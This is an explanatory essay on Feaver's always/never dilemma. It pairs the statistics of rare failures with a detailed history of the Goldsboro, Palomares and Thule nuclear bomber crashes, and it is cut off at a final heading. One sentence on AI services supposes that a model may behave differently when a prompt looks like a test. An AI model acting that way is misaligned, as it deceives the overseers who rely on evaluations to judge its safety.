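# The Always/Never Dilemma: Accident Risk in Nuclear Weapons That Are Rarely Used and AI That Is Used Constantly

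## What "always" and "never" demand, and how exposure to accidents is counted

The always/never dilemma is a problem in controlling nuclear weapons. Governments want the weapons always to work when a legitimate order arrives, and never to detonate otherwise, whether by accident or through an unauthorized act. The political scientist Peter Feaver named the dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a book on civilian control of the US arsenal. AI developers face a similar pair of demands, since they want systems that do what users legitimately ask and do no harm. Nuclear weapons and AI differ greatly in how often anyone finds out whether a system meets these demands.

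A nuclear arsenal consists of warheads and bombs; the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry them; and the people, codes and communication links through which a leader would order their use. Nine states have one, and in 2014 the United States and Russia each had about 1,640 long-range warheads deployed, according to *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute.

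A large AI service such as ChatGPT runs many copies of a trained model at once in data centers. The model is a very large file of numbers that turns an input into an output. Customers reach it through an app, filters screen their requests and its answers, and staff look for faults and periodically replace the model with a newer one.

### How a safeguard can disable a weapon

Feaver (2017) explained both demands in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to the US Senate. The "always" demand follows from deterrence, which depends on an adversary believing that the United States could strike back even after a devastating attack. A rival who thought a clever first strike would leave the arsenal useless would have a reason to strike early in any crisis. The "never" demand follows from the damage a single detonation would do and the chance that it would set off an escalating war. Specialists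 call the assurance that weapons will fire on order positive control, and the assurance that they will not fire otherwise negative control. Vipin Narang, in a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), treats the balance between them as each state's answer to Feaver's problem.

In *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (1993) restated the dilemma as a list of orders to the armed forces. American commanders had to be able to destroy many kinds of Soviet targets at any time, whether the United States struck first or had already absorbed a catastrophic attack. They also had to prevent serious accidents, accidental detonations and unauthorized use. Sagan thought this assignment was impossible, and that the military had carried it out worse than the public knew, though better than anyone had reason to expect.

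The two demands conflict because a safeguard between the order and the explosion can fail either by allowing a wrongful detonation or by blocking a rightful one. Many US weapons contain an environmental sensing device, a switch that closes only after the weapon has gone through the spin, acceleration or change of altitude of a real delivery. The switch stays open if the weapon falls off a loading cart, but if the switch sticks during a real delivery, the warhead is a dud. A permissive action link, which is a coded lock, prevents a thief from using a weapon, but it also stops a rightful crew that never receives the code.

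In the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, proposed adding sensing switches to missile warheads. The Army objected that another switch would hurt reliability, as the Sandia engineer Weaver recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. Weaver calls the trade-off between safety and reliability "perceived", and simple arithmetic shows why an engineer might choose that word. Suppose a switch closes on 999 of 1,000 genuine commands and closes wrongly in one of 1,000 accidents. If two such switches in a row fail independently, the chance of a wrongful signal getting through is one in a million per accident. They would reduce reliability by about 0.2%, or about three duds in an arsenal of 1,640 warheads, which is a small loss for that much added safety.

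But these numbers are based on the assumption that duds occur singly and at random. A commander might worry that a design fault common to every copy of the switch would disable the whole stockpile at once, a risk that an average failure rate does not describe. Also, no one in the 1950s could be sure that the true rate was one in 1,000.

Procedures involve the same conflict as hardware. A president can authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if communications fail. This supports "always" because the weapons could still be used after a surprise attack on the capital, but it also lets more people start a nuclear war by mistake. Giles David Arceneaux and Feaver describe the range of arrangements in a chapter of *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022), edited by Narang and Sagan. Under "delegative" control, officers in the field hold usable weapons even in peacetime. Under "assertive"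 control, political leaders keep the weapons under central lock until late in a crisis, and accept that an enemy might destroy the leadership before it can release them.

The two-person rule requires at least two people to agree before a step involving nuclear weapons can go ahead, so it works like two switches in a row. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) found that every nuclear-armed state claims to follow some version of the rule except North Korea, about which little information exists. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command whom Borrie quotes, found that the "always" and "never" requirements clashed most in Cold War crises, when measures for launching quickly competed with measures against mistaken launch.

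Feaver does not think any single setting is correct. He argued in the Senate testimony that the right balance shifts with technology and with the threats a country faces, but also that earlier leaders had found improvements that did not worsen the dilemma. A better switch can reduce both kinds of error, so there is a strict trade-off between them only when the quality of the switch is fixed.

### The rare function and the constant one

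Nuclear weapons have two functions, and only one of them, detonation on order, is rarely used. It has happened in war twice, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Since then, Feaver and Geers write in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, the US military has always prepared for nuclear war and never fought one. A weapon may therefore lie dormant for decades but must still be available the moment the president calls for it, according to a press release for *Always/Never*, Sandia National Laboratories' documentary on the history of weapon safety.

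A nuclear weapon must stay inert at every moment from assembly to retirement, whether it is in a bunker, on a truck, under repair or aboard an aircraft in trouble. All of that time counts as a trial, though an hour in a bunker is a much milder trial than a fire aboard a bomber. Nuclear weapons therefore have a very long record of staying inert but almost no record of detonating as intended.

Deterrence ties the two functions together because it requires keeping complete weapons ready, close to missiles and aircraft, where fires, falls and human mistakes can affect them. Weaver cites an early US study that estimated a one in ten million chance of an accidental nuclear explosion over the lifetime of a weapon kept in storage. For hydrogen bombs loaded onto planes, the same study estimated a one in five chance that one would go off in any decade. These were guesses made from little data, and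 the two figures measure different things, since the first concerns a single weapon and the second a fleet. Still, it is clear enough that keeping weapons ready for deterrence also exposes them to more accidents.

AI has to be used to bring benefits, since an idle model produces neither revenue nor deterrence. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* follows the political scientist Michael Horowitz in likening AI more to electricity than to nuclear weapons, because people build it into other activities. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contrasts the purely military value of nuclear weapons with AI's large value in both commerce and war. A customer who gets a wrong answer once in a hundred requests may still save time on the other ninety-nine, so companies release models they know will make mistakes.

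Computer security offers a precedent for this tolerance. Feaver and Geers observe that somebody is attacking American networks at nearly every moment, and that the country tolerates a high level of minor attacks but has little tolerance for a catastrophic one. They doubt that the always/never dilemma applies to cyber weapons in quite the same way as it does to nuclear weapons. AI probably belongs in the same intermediate position, since accepting everyday errors does not mean accepting catastrophic ones. A chart in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) lists catastrophic risk as something AI and nuclear weapons share, and general-purpose use as something only AI has.

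AI safeguards make the same two errors as a warhead's switches. Suppose one in 10,000 requests to a chatbot is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, the filter would stop 99 of the 100 harmful ones, let one through, and block about 10,000 harmless ones. The company running it can review a sample of blocked and allowed requests the next morning, loosen or tighten the filter, and measure again, which no commander can do with a warhead.

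### The arithmetic of exposure

Exposure is the number of opportunities for a given failure. Analysts count it in units that suit the hazard, such as requests for a chatbot, miles for a car, flights for an aircraft, and weapon-years or accidents for a bomb. One weapon-year is one weapon kept for one year, so 1,640 warheads kept for a decade add up to 16,400 weapon-years.

A failure rate needs a stated unit to be meaningful. Weaver describes the confusion that followed when US agencies neglected this in the 1960s. Some calculated the chance of a nuclear explosion assuming an accident had already happened, while others also factored in the chance of the accident. Readers could not tell whether a published probability was for one weapon or all of them, or for a year or a lifetime.

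Let p be the chance of failure on one occasion and n the number of occasions. The expected number of failures is simply n times p. The chance of at least one failure takes one more step. The chance that a single trial goes well is 1 − p, the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, and so the chance that at least one goes badly is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of one in a million, the results are these:

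| Uses (n) | Expected failures (np) | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

People tend to expect 100% in the middle row because they read one failure in a million as a guarantee of one failure in every million uses, but it is an average. Some runs of a million uses contain two or three failures, and 37% contain none. At a billion uses, the count varies proportionally little and will nearly always fall between about 940 and 1,060. Whoever runs the service then sees failures every day, though a single user would not meet one in several lifetimes.

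The reverse problem is to work out how large p could still be after n trials without a failure. Statisticians usually take the value of p at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance, which means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n independent trials with no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Three hundred uses without a failure therefore show only that the rate is below about 1%. A system that fails on average once in 200 uses would pass such a test more than a fifth of the time.

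It therefore takes about three million trials without a failure to support a rate of one in a million by experience alone. A service that handles 100 million requests a day reaches that number in 43 minutes. Makers of driverless cars need far longer, because fatal crashes are rare per mile and each mile takes time to drive. In 1968 the US government set a limit of one in a million on the chance that an accident with a nuclear weapon would cause a nuclear explosion. Weaver counts five accidents with American nuclear weapons in 1950, the first year that had any. At five a year, three million accidents would take 600,000 years.

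Counting years instead of accidents still leaves a high upper limit on the risk. When Weaver wrote in 2014, almost 70 years after the first bombs, no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident or without authority. If each year counts as one trial, the rule of three puts the chance of such a detonation below about 4% a year. A constant risk of 4% a year would make an accidental nuclear explosion more likely than not within two decades. Nobody proposes that the true figure is that high, but the clean record alone cannot show that it is much lower. Borrie notes that most people would refuse to board an airliner with one chance in 10,000 of crashing.

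The same rule limits what anyone can prove about "always". To show through test firings alone that fewer than 1% of warheads would fail, a government would have to fire about 300 without a dud.

### What breaks the formulas

These formulas all assume that trials are independent, meaning one outcome doesn't affect the next, and identical, meaning p is the same in every trial. Real exposure seldom meets either condition.

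Weaver counts more than 30 American accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960, in addition to five in 1950. Those involving early weapons add nothing to the count of exposure to accidental nuclear explosions, because crews kept the nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use, so a crash could not have caused one. The relevant count began close to zero in the late 1950s, when the United States moved to sealed-pit weapons, which contain their nuclear material from the day of manufacture. Around 1968, Sandia's safety engineers concluded that the accidents on record were too few, and the range of possible fires and crashes too wide, for any meaningful estimate of how weapons would fare in the next accident.

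Even a long, perfectly uniform record can mislead if conditions change. Borrie cites the essayist Nassim Taleb's example, adapted from Bertrand Russell, of a turkey that a farmer feeds every day until just before Thanksgiving. After 300 feedings, the rule of three would put the turkey's daily risk below 1%. The calculation is correct, but the farmer's plans did not depend on the number of past feedings.

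AI services change faster than arsenals do. Companies replace the model, customers find new uses for it, and some users search for inputs that make it fail, so the inputs it receives are not a random sample. A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, in which case clean test results are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

Dependence between trials makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a service's failures come in blocks of 1,000 consecutive uses. Each use still has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and the expected number of failures in a million uses is still one. But those million uses are now only 1,000 separate trials. The chance of seeing any failure drops from 63% to 0.1%, and a million clean uses support an upper bound on the failure rate no lower than three in 1,000. A long clean record is then the most likely result whether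 or not the system is safe, and the first failure comes with 999 others. Identical copies of one model are prone to this pattern, since an input that defeats one copy will usually defeat the rest. Identical warheads with a common defect are prone to it too.

Independence also matters when designers combine safeguards. Weaver explains that two barriers, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing, have a one in a million chance of both failing only if nothing defeats both at once. Suppose that a fuel fire hot enough to ruin both occurs in one accident out of 10,000. The chance that both fail is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than one in a million, and a third barrier that melts in the same fire would not reduce it. Weaver adds that independence gets harder to achieve as a design grows more complex. Sagan's comparison of accident theories, which Borrie reproduces, includes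 the more pessimistic view that extra safeguards can cause accidents by making a system harder to understand and encouraging people to take more risks.

A count of zero accidents is only as reliable as the chance that someone would have noticed one. Nobody could miss a nuclear explosion, so the count of zero accidental detonations is sound. The lesser failures leading up to one are much easier to miss or keep secret, and Sagan had to search formerly classified archives to find the close calls behind what looked like an excellent safety record. He concluded that people who expect nuclear weapons to stay safe indefinitely should have to prove it without citing a perfect record, which never existed. AI companies miss everyday errors because users who believe a wrong answer don't report it. Their failure counts are therefore too low, by an amount that can't be worked out from the counts alone.

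## The Goldsboro crash of 1961

One of the close calls behind the arsenal's clean record happened near Goldsboro, North Carolina, on 24 January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up in the air and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out. Each was about 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to *Brush with Catastrophe* (Hancock, 2021), an article for the US National Archives. Neither exploded. Engineers who took the bombs apart found that the breakup had started the firing sequence in both, and that in one of them a single switch had stopped it. Newspapers reported the crash the next day, but most of the engineers' findings stayed classified for decades.

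### Why the nuclear core moved inside the bomb

Both bombs were sealed-pit weapons, a design then only a few years old. The pit is the core of plutonium or enriched uranium that conventional explosives squeeze to start a chain reaction. Older bombs had removable cores, and anyone could see whether the core was missing. *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified papers from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, includes a 1987 review by R. N. Brodie of Sandia. Brodie called the safety of the older bombs "visible and almost absolute".

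Installing the separate core took time, though, and Cold War planners feared a Soviet surprise attack that would leave them very little. In 1958 a paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, called for part of the bomber force to stand "fully armed and ready for instant implementation" of war plans. Installing the core also required a mechanism that could jam. The original Mark 39 had such a mechanism, but the next version had a sealed pit instead, which made the bomb lighter and let it run on smaller batteries. Weaver adds that sealed pits were safer for the people who handled the weapons.

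The change strengthened "always." Because everything needed for a nuclear explosion was now inside the casing, "never" depended on switches that kept electrical energy away from the detonators.

The Joint Chiefs were confident in those switches. They wrote in March 1958 that the risk of an accidental detonation was a "negligible factor", because a sealed-pit weapon could not fire until four separate control mechanisms had operated. That August, an officer briefing President Eisenhower said the probability "approaches zero". Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for building the weapons, was less comfortable because a crash could set off the conventional explosives and scatter plutonium even without a nuclear explosion.

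In a February 1959 survey, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designed the switches, described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". The survey was probably the work of a young physicist named Carl Carlson. He reasoned that a perfectly safe weapon would be useless, so anyone who wanted a useful one had to accept some risk and try to make it small. The total risk would grow with the number of weapons. Carlson worried that an accidental explosion might look like the start of a nuclear war, and recommended that the Defense Department report every accident and incident to the Atomic Energy Commission. The armed services had been reluctant to hand over the accident records needed to calculate the percentages.

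Carlson put the chance of a weapon detonating spontaneously, excluding human error, at one in a hundred million. The survey also closely examined the cockpit control box that armed the bombs. William Stevens, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia for about 30 years, recalled in a history published by the National Security Archive (2022) that safety experts thought the box made it "too easy to arm a bomb". Their remedy was a second cockpit switch, placed away from the first so that another crew member had to confirm the decision. The B-52 that crashed at Goldsboro had both switches.

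### The breakup

The bomber was flying airborne alert, the practice of keeping nuclear-armed B-52s in the air around the clock. H. D. Bickelman, a Sandia engineer who went to the site, described the flight in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961). While the plane refueled over the Atlantic, the tanker's crew saw fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. Controllers at the base told the pilot to stay over the ocean and burn off fuel. Then the hole in the wing widened, the plane lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes, and the controllers called it in to land. At about 10,000 feet, the plane went out of control as the pilot checked how it would handle on landing, and the right wing gave way. Five of the eight men aboard survived. They reported that both bombs were still in place when they bailed out, with every switch on "safe".

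To drop a Mark 39 on purpose, the crew had to do two things. They had to send a 28-volt signal to the arm/safe switch, a rotary switch inside the bomb, to turn it from "safe" to "arm". They also had to pull a lanyard, a cord running from the cockpit to the bomb bay, to remove the safing pins that held two arming rods in the bomb. The rods then slid out as the bomb left its rack, which triggered a small pulse generator.

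The generator switched on a low-voltage battery and started a timer, and a parachute opened to slow the fall. A pressure switch closed once the bomb had fallen far enough. If the arm/safe switch was set to "arm", current could then pass through it and connect the firing circuit. After 42 seconds the timer fired a high-voltage battery to charge that circuit, and crystals in the nose gave the signal to detonate when the bomb hit the ground.

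The two bombs got through different parts of this sequence:

| Part | Purpose | Bomb with the open parachute | Bomb that fell freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safing pins | Keep the arming rods in until the crew pulled the lanyard | Came out | Came out |
| Pulse generator and low-voltage battery | Supply power only after release | Fired | Fired |
| Pressure switch | Close only after a long enough fall | All contacts closed | Two contacts closed |
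| Timer | Give the bomber time to escape | Ran all 42 seconds | Stopped after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | Charge the firing circuit | Fired | Did not fire |
| Arm/safe switch | Block the firing circuit until the crew armed the bomb | On "safe" | Read "arm", but with broken contacts |

The bomb whose parachute opened left the plane at about 9,000 feet. It landed upright with its nose 18 inches into the soil and its parachute caught in the trees. The other bomb came loose at a lower altitude, and its parachute never opened, for reasons Bickelman could not establish. It broke apart underground and left a crater nine feet wide. Recovery teams dug out its first stage about 20 feet down but never found the second stage, which contained uranium. The government bought an easement that still forbids deep digging there.

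The pins came out because the lanyard was fastened in the pilots' compartment. As the plane tore apart, the distance between the cockpit and the bomb bay changed, and the cord pulled the pins just as a crew member would have. Bickelman inferred this from the undamaged pin holes, which were consistent with a straight pull. Gravity then drew out the rods. The other devices correctly detected a fall, but pressure and elapsed time are much the same in an accidental fall as in a deliberate one. Weaver asks how such a sensor could ever distinguish the two. In the Mark 39, only the arm/safe switch depended on a crew decision that a falling aircraft could not easily reproduce.

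The lanyard was a concession to readiness because it let the crew free the bombs without leaving the cockpit. In a February 1959 letter, General Thomas Power, head of the Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers, had criticized the lanyard on operational grounds and proposed a different arrangement. He called an accidental detonation "extremely remote" and asked for a balance between safety and "quick reaction time".

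### How close the bombs came

Accounts of the parachuted bomb agree that its arm/safe switch stayed on "safe" and that nearly everything else worked, but they disagree about how much danger this left. Bickelman wrote that the safety features of both bombs "behaved in a normal manner" and that no hazard resulted. By his reasoning, the design had worked, because a bomb that leaves an aircraft with its main switch on "safe" should go through its sequence and stop at that switch.

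Two of his colleagues, J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland, were more worried in their own analysis that month. They agreed that the main switch had done its job, but concluded that nobody could rely on pins attached to a lanyard to keep the sequence from starting in a crash. A better arm/safe switch already existed, which also kept the low-voltage battery from coming on when set to "safe". Officials had approved the new switch in January 1960, a year before the crash, but technicians had not yet installed it in either bomb. De Montmollin and Hoagland urged the Air Force to speed up the installation.

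Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapon safety at Sandia, took the gloomiest view in a 1969 memo subtitled "How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb". He corrected a popular book's exaggeration of the bombs' power but agreed with its author that the country had come close to disaster. Jones counted four safety mechanisms in the bomb and found that the breakup and fall had defeated three of them. The fourth was "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". He argued that in a breakup, torn wiring could easily send a stray current down the line that armed the bomb, and that this could have caused a nuclear explosion. When the memo became public, The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013) reported his conclusion that the Mark 39 lacked "adequate safety for the airborne-alert role".

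The switch's record supports Jones. Weaver describes flights on which it had moved to "arm" because of a shorted wire or a crew member's mistake. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, transcribes part of a film that Sandia made for its own staff, in which an engineer mentions "some 30-some incidents" of switches of this kind operating inadvertently. Sandia's *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* also cites "many prearming incidents" with such switches. Seven weeks after Goldsboro, another B-52 carrying two Mark 39s crashed near Yuba City, California. The improved switch in those bombs should have kept the battery off, but the battery in one of them came on anyway. Investigators thought the likeliest cause was a short circuit that bypassed the switch. The suspected short was in a different circuit from the one Jones had in mind, so Yuba City does not prove his scenario, but it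 does make it more plausible.

Robert McNamara, who had become secretary of defense days before the Goldsboro crash, said in 1963 that a nuclear explosion had been averted there by "literally the failure of two wires to cross". He was arguing against letting commanders use nuclear weapons without a president's order. In Arms Control Wonk's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2013), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon attributed the world's escape from accidental nuclear explosions partly to "plain dumb luck".

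According to Wellerstein, the parachuted bomb's own firing circuit was one switch away from setting off its conventional explosives as designed, at full power. People who doubt that the bomb was close to exploding often point out that an accident is unlikely to set off all the explosives at the same instant, as a nuclear explosion requires, but this is irrelevant when the bomb's own circuit would have fired them. Wellerstein adds that because the bomb would have exploded on the ground, it would also have produced heavy fallout, with hazardous levels over tens of thousands of square miles.

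Counts of how many steps the bomb completed are less helpful than they look. Hancock mentions claims of five out of six and six out of seven, while Jones counts three out of four. The totals depend on how each person groups the parts, and none is a probability. Most of the steps were bound to follow once the pins came out and the bomb fell, so they were effects of a single failure.

The free-falling bomb caused more alarm at first. People at the site thought from the crater that its conventional explosives had gone off. Jack ReVelle, a bomb disposal officer, later recalled his sergeant digging up the arm/safe switch and telling him it was "on arm". Sandia found that the impact had turned the indicator and torn the switch's moving parts from its contacts, so the switch had never armed the bomb electrically. The bomb could not have exploded even with a working switch on "arm", because it hit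 the ground before the timer could fire the high-voltage battery.

Later writers disagreed about this bomb. The National Security Archive at first named it as the closer call, then corrected itself after hearing from the journalist Eric Schlosser, who had obtained Jones's memo. Brodie's 1987 review states that the bomb's conventional explosives detonated on impact. Bickelman found no sign of this, and Hancock reports that the recovery team dug up all 92 detonators and the explosive blocks, which would not have survived a detonation. Brodie was probably repeating the first impression from the crater.

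### What one near miss reveals about a probability

In 1958 the Joint Chiefs had drawn comfort from the number of mechanisms that had to operate before a weapon could explode. If four independent safeguards each failed in one accident out of 1,000, all four would fail together in only one accident out of a trillion. But if a breakup can defeat three of them at once, the chance of an explosion in a breakup rises to about one in 1,000, which is a billion times higher. The Joint Chiefs' list of four may not match Jones's, but Goldsboro showed that the Mark 39's safeguards were not independent.

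One accident was enough to discredit the pins, because a safeguard that fails in its first few real tests is very unlikely to be a good one. The failure at Goldsboro was 500 times more likely if pins came out in half of all breakups than if they came out in only one in 1,000, so the accident strongly favors the higher rate over the lower one.

The arm/safe switch held, but a success is much weaker evidence than a failure. A switch that failed in half of all aircraft breakups would have had a one-in-two chance of holding that night, and a nearly perfect switch would almost certainly have held, so the outcome favors the good switch by only two to one. By the exact equation behind the rule of three, one trial without a failure shows only that the failure rate is below 95%, at 95% confidence. Counting the other bomb's switch as a second success lowers the limit to 78%, but this overstates the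 evidence because both switches went through the same crash.

The engineer who mentioned the 30-odd inadvertent operations didn't say how many flights they occurred in, so their rate is unknown. If they happened in 1,000 flights with bombs aboard, a bomb had about a 3% chance of being on "arm" during a given flight, compared with 0.03% if there were 100,000 flights. The difference matters because, according to Brodie, a nuclear explosion would have followed if the switch in the parachuted bomb had already moved to "arm" before the breakup.

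Flight records also cannot measure the danger that worried Jones, a short circuit during the breakup. Brodie observed that any 28-volt source could turn the switch, and that the wire leading to it might be tens of feet long. He asked how anyone could argue that such a voltage would never reach the switch in a severe accident. Rather than wait for more crashes, Sandia's engineers later burned and crushed components in the laboratory, which led them to new kinds of switch.

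Organizations can use near misses to estimate risk only if they remember them. An official Strategic Air Command history of 1988 wrongly stated that the alert flights had gone without incident until 1966, which Sagan cites as a sign of how thoroughly the command had forgotten its own accidents. Sandia's engineers remembered better. Their next safety survey, in October 1961, listed equipment malfunctions as "never assumed to be negligible", and Stevens, who helped finish it, wrote decades later that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

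The Air Force took every unmodified Mark 39 of the Goldsboro type out of service until technicians had replaced its arm/safe switch. B-52s continued to fly patrols with hydrogen bombs aboard for another seven years.

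## The Palomares and Thule crashes, and the end of nuclear-armed patrols

Airborne alert protected part of the bomber force from surprise attack, since a Soviet missile could destroy a B-52 on its runway but not one already in the air near the Arctic. General Power's command first tested the idea in the autumn of 1958, in an exercise called Head Start that flew B-52s around the clock from Loring Air Force Base in Maine. It was the first exercise to use sealed-pit weapons (Burr, 2010). John McCone of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted all the flights kept to Loring, so that a crash on takeoff or landing would scatter plutonium at one base instead of several. His worry was reasonable, because one B-52 had caught fire at Loring that June and another had crashed near the base in early September. President Eisenhower did not let the crews load nuclear weapons until a month into the exercise.

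By early 1961 crews had flown more than 6,000 of these missions. Each lasted 24 hours and required midair refueling. Some flights went south across the Atlantic to the Mediterranean, and others circled Canada.

### Palomares, January 1966

On 17 January 1966, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs on the southern route approached its tanker near the coast of Spain for the mission's third refueling. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011), the bomber came in a little too fast. The tanker's refueling boom struck a lengthwise beam in the bomber's fuselage, and the left wing snapped off. Both aircraft crashed, killing seven of the eleven men aboard.

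Three of the bombs fell around the village of Palomares, one near the beach, one in a tomato field and one near a cemetery. The conventional explosives went off in two of them, according to Strategic Air Command's official history of alert operations (1991), though the National Security Archive puts the number at three. The blasts did not cause a nuclear explosion, but they scattered plutonium, as Lewis Strauss had feared in 1958. Time magazine had told its readers in 1961 that "at worst, only the TNT in an unarmed H-bomb explodes on impact", which was a fairly accurate forecast of Palomares but left out the plutonium.

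More than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the clean-up and shipped 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation to the United States. The Air Force kept track of the 26 people who might have been most seriously exposed. It reviewed the records again in 2001 and concluded that exposure had been minimal, though it was assessing its own staff and its own accident.

The fourth bomb had fallen into the sea, and the Navy searched with more than 30 ships and the research submersible *Alvin*. Because Spain's government had asked the Americans not to discuss the nuclear side of the accident, Air Force press officers told reporters during the search that they were looking for "the thing that is not a bomb". The Navy raised the bomb after 80 days with dents, a slashed tail and its switch still on "safe".

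### Thule, January 1968

The second crash happened on 21 January 1968, near Thule Air Base in Greenland. The plane was a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs and an extra pilot. Someone had put additional seat cushions too close to a heat source, and several hours into the flight they started to smoke. The crew emptied every fire extinguisher, but smoke filled the cabin and they bailed out before they could reach the runway at Thule. Six of the seven survived. The empty plane hit the frozen surface of North Star Bay and burned, and all four bombs broke up.

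The bombs contained more than 13 pounds of plutonium. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that about half of it lay along the blackened streak on the ice, perhaps half a pound was lodged in the ice, and the rest was in the wreckage. Some 700 people from 70 agencies worked on the clean-up, in temperatures that averaged −25°F and at first without sunlight. They removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated snow, ice and water, enough to fill more than two Olympic swimming pools. The last containers left by ship in September. A team of American and Danish officials judged that the remaining radioactivity was not hazardous to people or wildlife.

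Strategic Air Command's history overstates the cleanup when it credits the recovery team with removing all four weapons and "all possible traces" of radioactive material. Searchers never found a uranium part, about the size of a field marshal's baton, from the second stage of one bomb. A BBC story later suggested that a whole bomb had gone missing, but the National Security Archive finds the Danish scholar Svend Aage Christensen's rebuttal convincing.

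Denmark, which governed Greenland, did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory. American officials thought a 1951 defense agreement let them operate freely there and, as Burr recounts, never asked permission for the flights. Danish officials gradually worked out what the bombers carried but kept quiet about it until one crashed.

### How often the patrols crashed

At the end of 1965 the command had about 26 bombers waiting on alert at their bases for every one in the air, but those in the air had a large share of the accidents. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) counts 32 accidents in the history of American nuclear weapons, and four of them were crashes of B-52s on airborne alert. A fifth bomber crashed in Maryland in 1964 while flying home with two bombs aboard.

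| Date | Place | What brought the bomber down | Bombs aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1961 | Goldsboro, North Carolina | Fuel leak and failure of the right wing | 2 |
| March 1961 | Yuba City, California | Loss of cabin pressure, then lack of fuel | 2 |
| January 1964 | Near Grantsville, Maryland (flight home) | Turbulence that tore off the tail | 2 |
| January 1966 | Palomares, Spain | Collision with the tanker | 4 |
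| January 1968 | Thule, Greenland | Cabin fire | 4 |

Calculating a rate also requires the number of flights, which can be estimated from the command's history. It lists how many B-52s were on airborne alert on the last day of each year. For 1959 to 1967, the figures are 11, 6, 10, 12, 11, 9, 12, 3 and 4, a total of 78. If each figure is typical of its year, bombers on alert spent a total of 78 years in the air, or about 680,000 hours. If each flight lasted 24 hours, that is about 28,500 flights.

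Year-end snapshots are a crude basis for this estimate, but the figures for 1959 and 1960 imply about 6,200 flights, which is consistent with the command's own count of "more than 6,000" by early 1961.

Four crashes in 28,500 flights is about one in 7,000, or one in 5,700 if the Maryland crash is counted. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 2,800 to one in 26,000. The risk to a single crew was modest, but with 12 bombers in the air the command flew about 4,400 missions a year, so it could expect a crash roughly every 19 months.

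During the Cuban missile crisis of October and November 1962, the command raised the number of bombers in the air from 12 to 66, according to American Heritage. President Kennedy afterwards gave General Power a plaque for a perfect flight safety record. A month at that level is about 2,000 flights, and at the same rate of one crash in 7,000 flights, the chance of completing them all without a crash is about 75%. The crews flew well, but a month without a crash was likely even at the usual rate.

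The record provides much less evidence about what a crash would do to the bombs. None of the 12 bombs aboard the four crashed patrols produced a nuclear explosion. If each crash counts as one trial, this shows only that the chance of a nuclear explosion was below 53% per crash, at 95% confidence. Nobody thought the chance was anywhere near that high, but the airborne alert program was having a crash every year or two and could not measure the risk that one would cause a nuclear explosion.

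Airborne alert also carried the risk that a crew would use its weapons without authorization. Three men had to authenticate an order before a plane turned toward its target, and Time's *SAC's Deadly Daily Dozen* called the system of coded orders "damnfool-proof". But the former B-52 pilot Don Clawson later wrote that no electronic lock on the aircraft stopped a crew from arming and dropping its bombs, so the system relied on the crew's integrity.

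### The bomber that watched the radar

The B-52 that crashed at Thule was there to keep headquarters from mistaking a communications failure for a Soviet attack. Thule had one of the large radars meant to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic, and planners expected the Soviet Union to attack it at the start of a war. If the station went silent, headquarters would not know whether a missile had destroyed it or a communications line had failed. Strategic Air Command therefore kept a B-52 above the station at all times so that the crew could report what had happened.

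Sagan made this arrangement a central case in *The Limits of Safety*. He considered what would have happened if the burning plane had hit the radar station instead of the bay. Headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, the combination that was supposed to indicate an attack and not a technical fault. The backup had therefore created a new way for a false report of attack to arise.

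Two separate communications links rarely fail in the same hour, so an officer who assumed the links were independent would have concluded from the loss of both that the Soviets had attacked. That conclusion would have been wrong if a single crash had caused both failures.

An accidental nuclear explosion at Thule would have been even more misleading, because headquarters would have had real evidence of a nuclear blast where it expected an attack to begin. Carl Carlson at Sandia had worried in 1959 that an accident could be mistaken for the start of a war.

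None of this happened. The radar kept working, and the chance that a falling bomber would hit it was always small. Communications links fail much more often than bombers crash into buildings, so the lookout plane may well have prevented more confusion than it risked causing. But it carried four hydrogen bombs, because the command had combined the lookout job with an ordinary alert mission. An unarmed plane could have kept watch with no risk of a nuclear explosion and no plutonium to clean up.

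### Normal accidents and high reliability

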